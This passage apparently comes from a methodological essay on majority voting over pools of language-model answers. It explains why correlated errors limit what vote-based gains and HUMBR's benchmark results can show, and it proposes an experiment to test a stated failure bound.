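When a right answer is present but loses, it is usually because a wrong answer attracted more agreement. In a pool of eight this may be bad luck that a larger pool would correct, but in a pool of 100 it usually means that the margin is negative. Then only a different way of recognising right answers would help, such as running the programs against known outputs. When the pool contains no right answer, even a perfect selector fails, and the system needs a better model or a reason to decline to answer.

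The oracle can't show whether the wrong answers differ from each other. If none of 100 programs is right, they may have 100 different bugs or all share one. A threshold would catch only the first case, so a developer also needs to record how many wrong answers agree with each other.

A gain in accuracy shows even less about the assumptions. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time on every yes-or-no question. Model B is right 75% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 15% of the time on the rest, where most of its answers repeat one misconception. A single answer from either model is right 60% of the time. A majority vote among seven answers is right 71% of the time for A and 70% for B, a difference that chance could produce on a test the size of TruthfulQA. But a vote among 101 answers would be right 98% of the time for A and 75% for B.

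Both developers could truthfully report that voting added about ten points, but only the first could promise that a larger pool would remove most of the remaining errors. HUMBR's benchmark results come from a single pool size, so we can't tell from them which case applies. They show that selection beat a single answer on those tasks, which is useful to someone with similar tasks, but they don't show that the errors were independent or that a failure bound held.

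Fang and colleagues would need a different experiment to test the bound. Before deployment, they would estimate each model's error rate and the correlations between errors, including errors by different models, and use these to predict how often at least 80% of the drafts for a regulation would be wrong. They would then check all sixteen drafts for each regulation in a random sample of new ones and count how often that many were wrong. A sample of a few hundred regulations could not confirm a rate of one in 10,000, but it could refute that rate if the true one were closer to one in a hundred.
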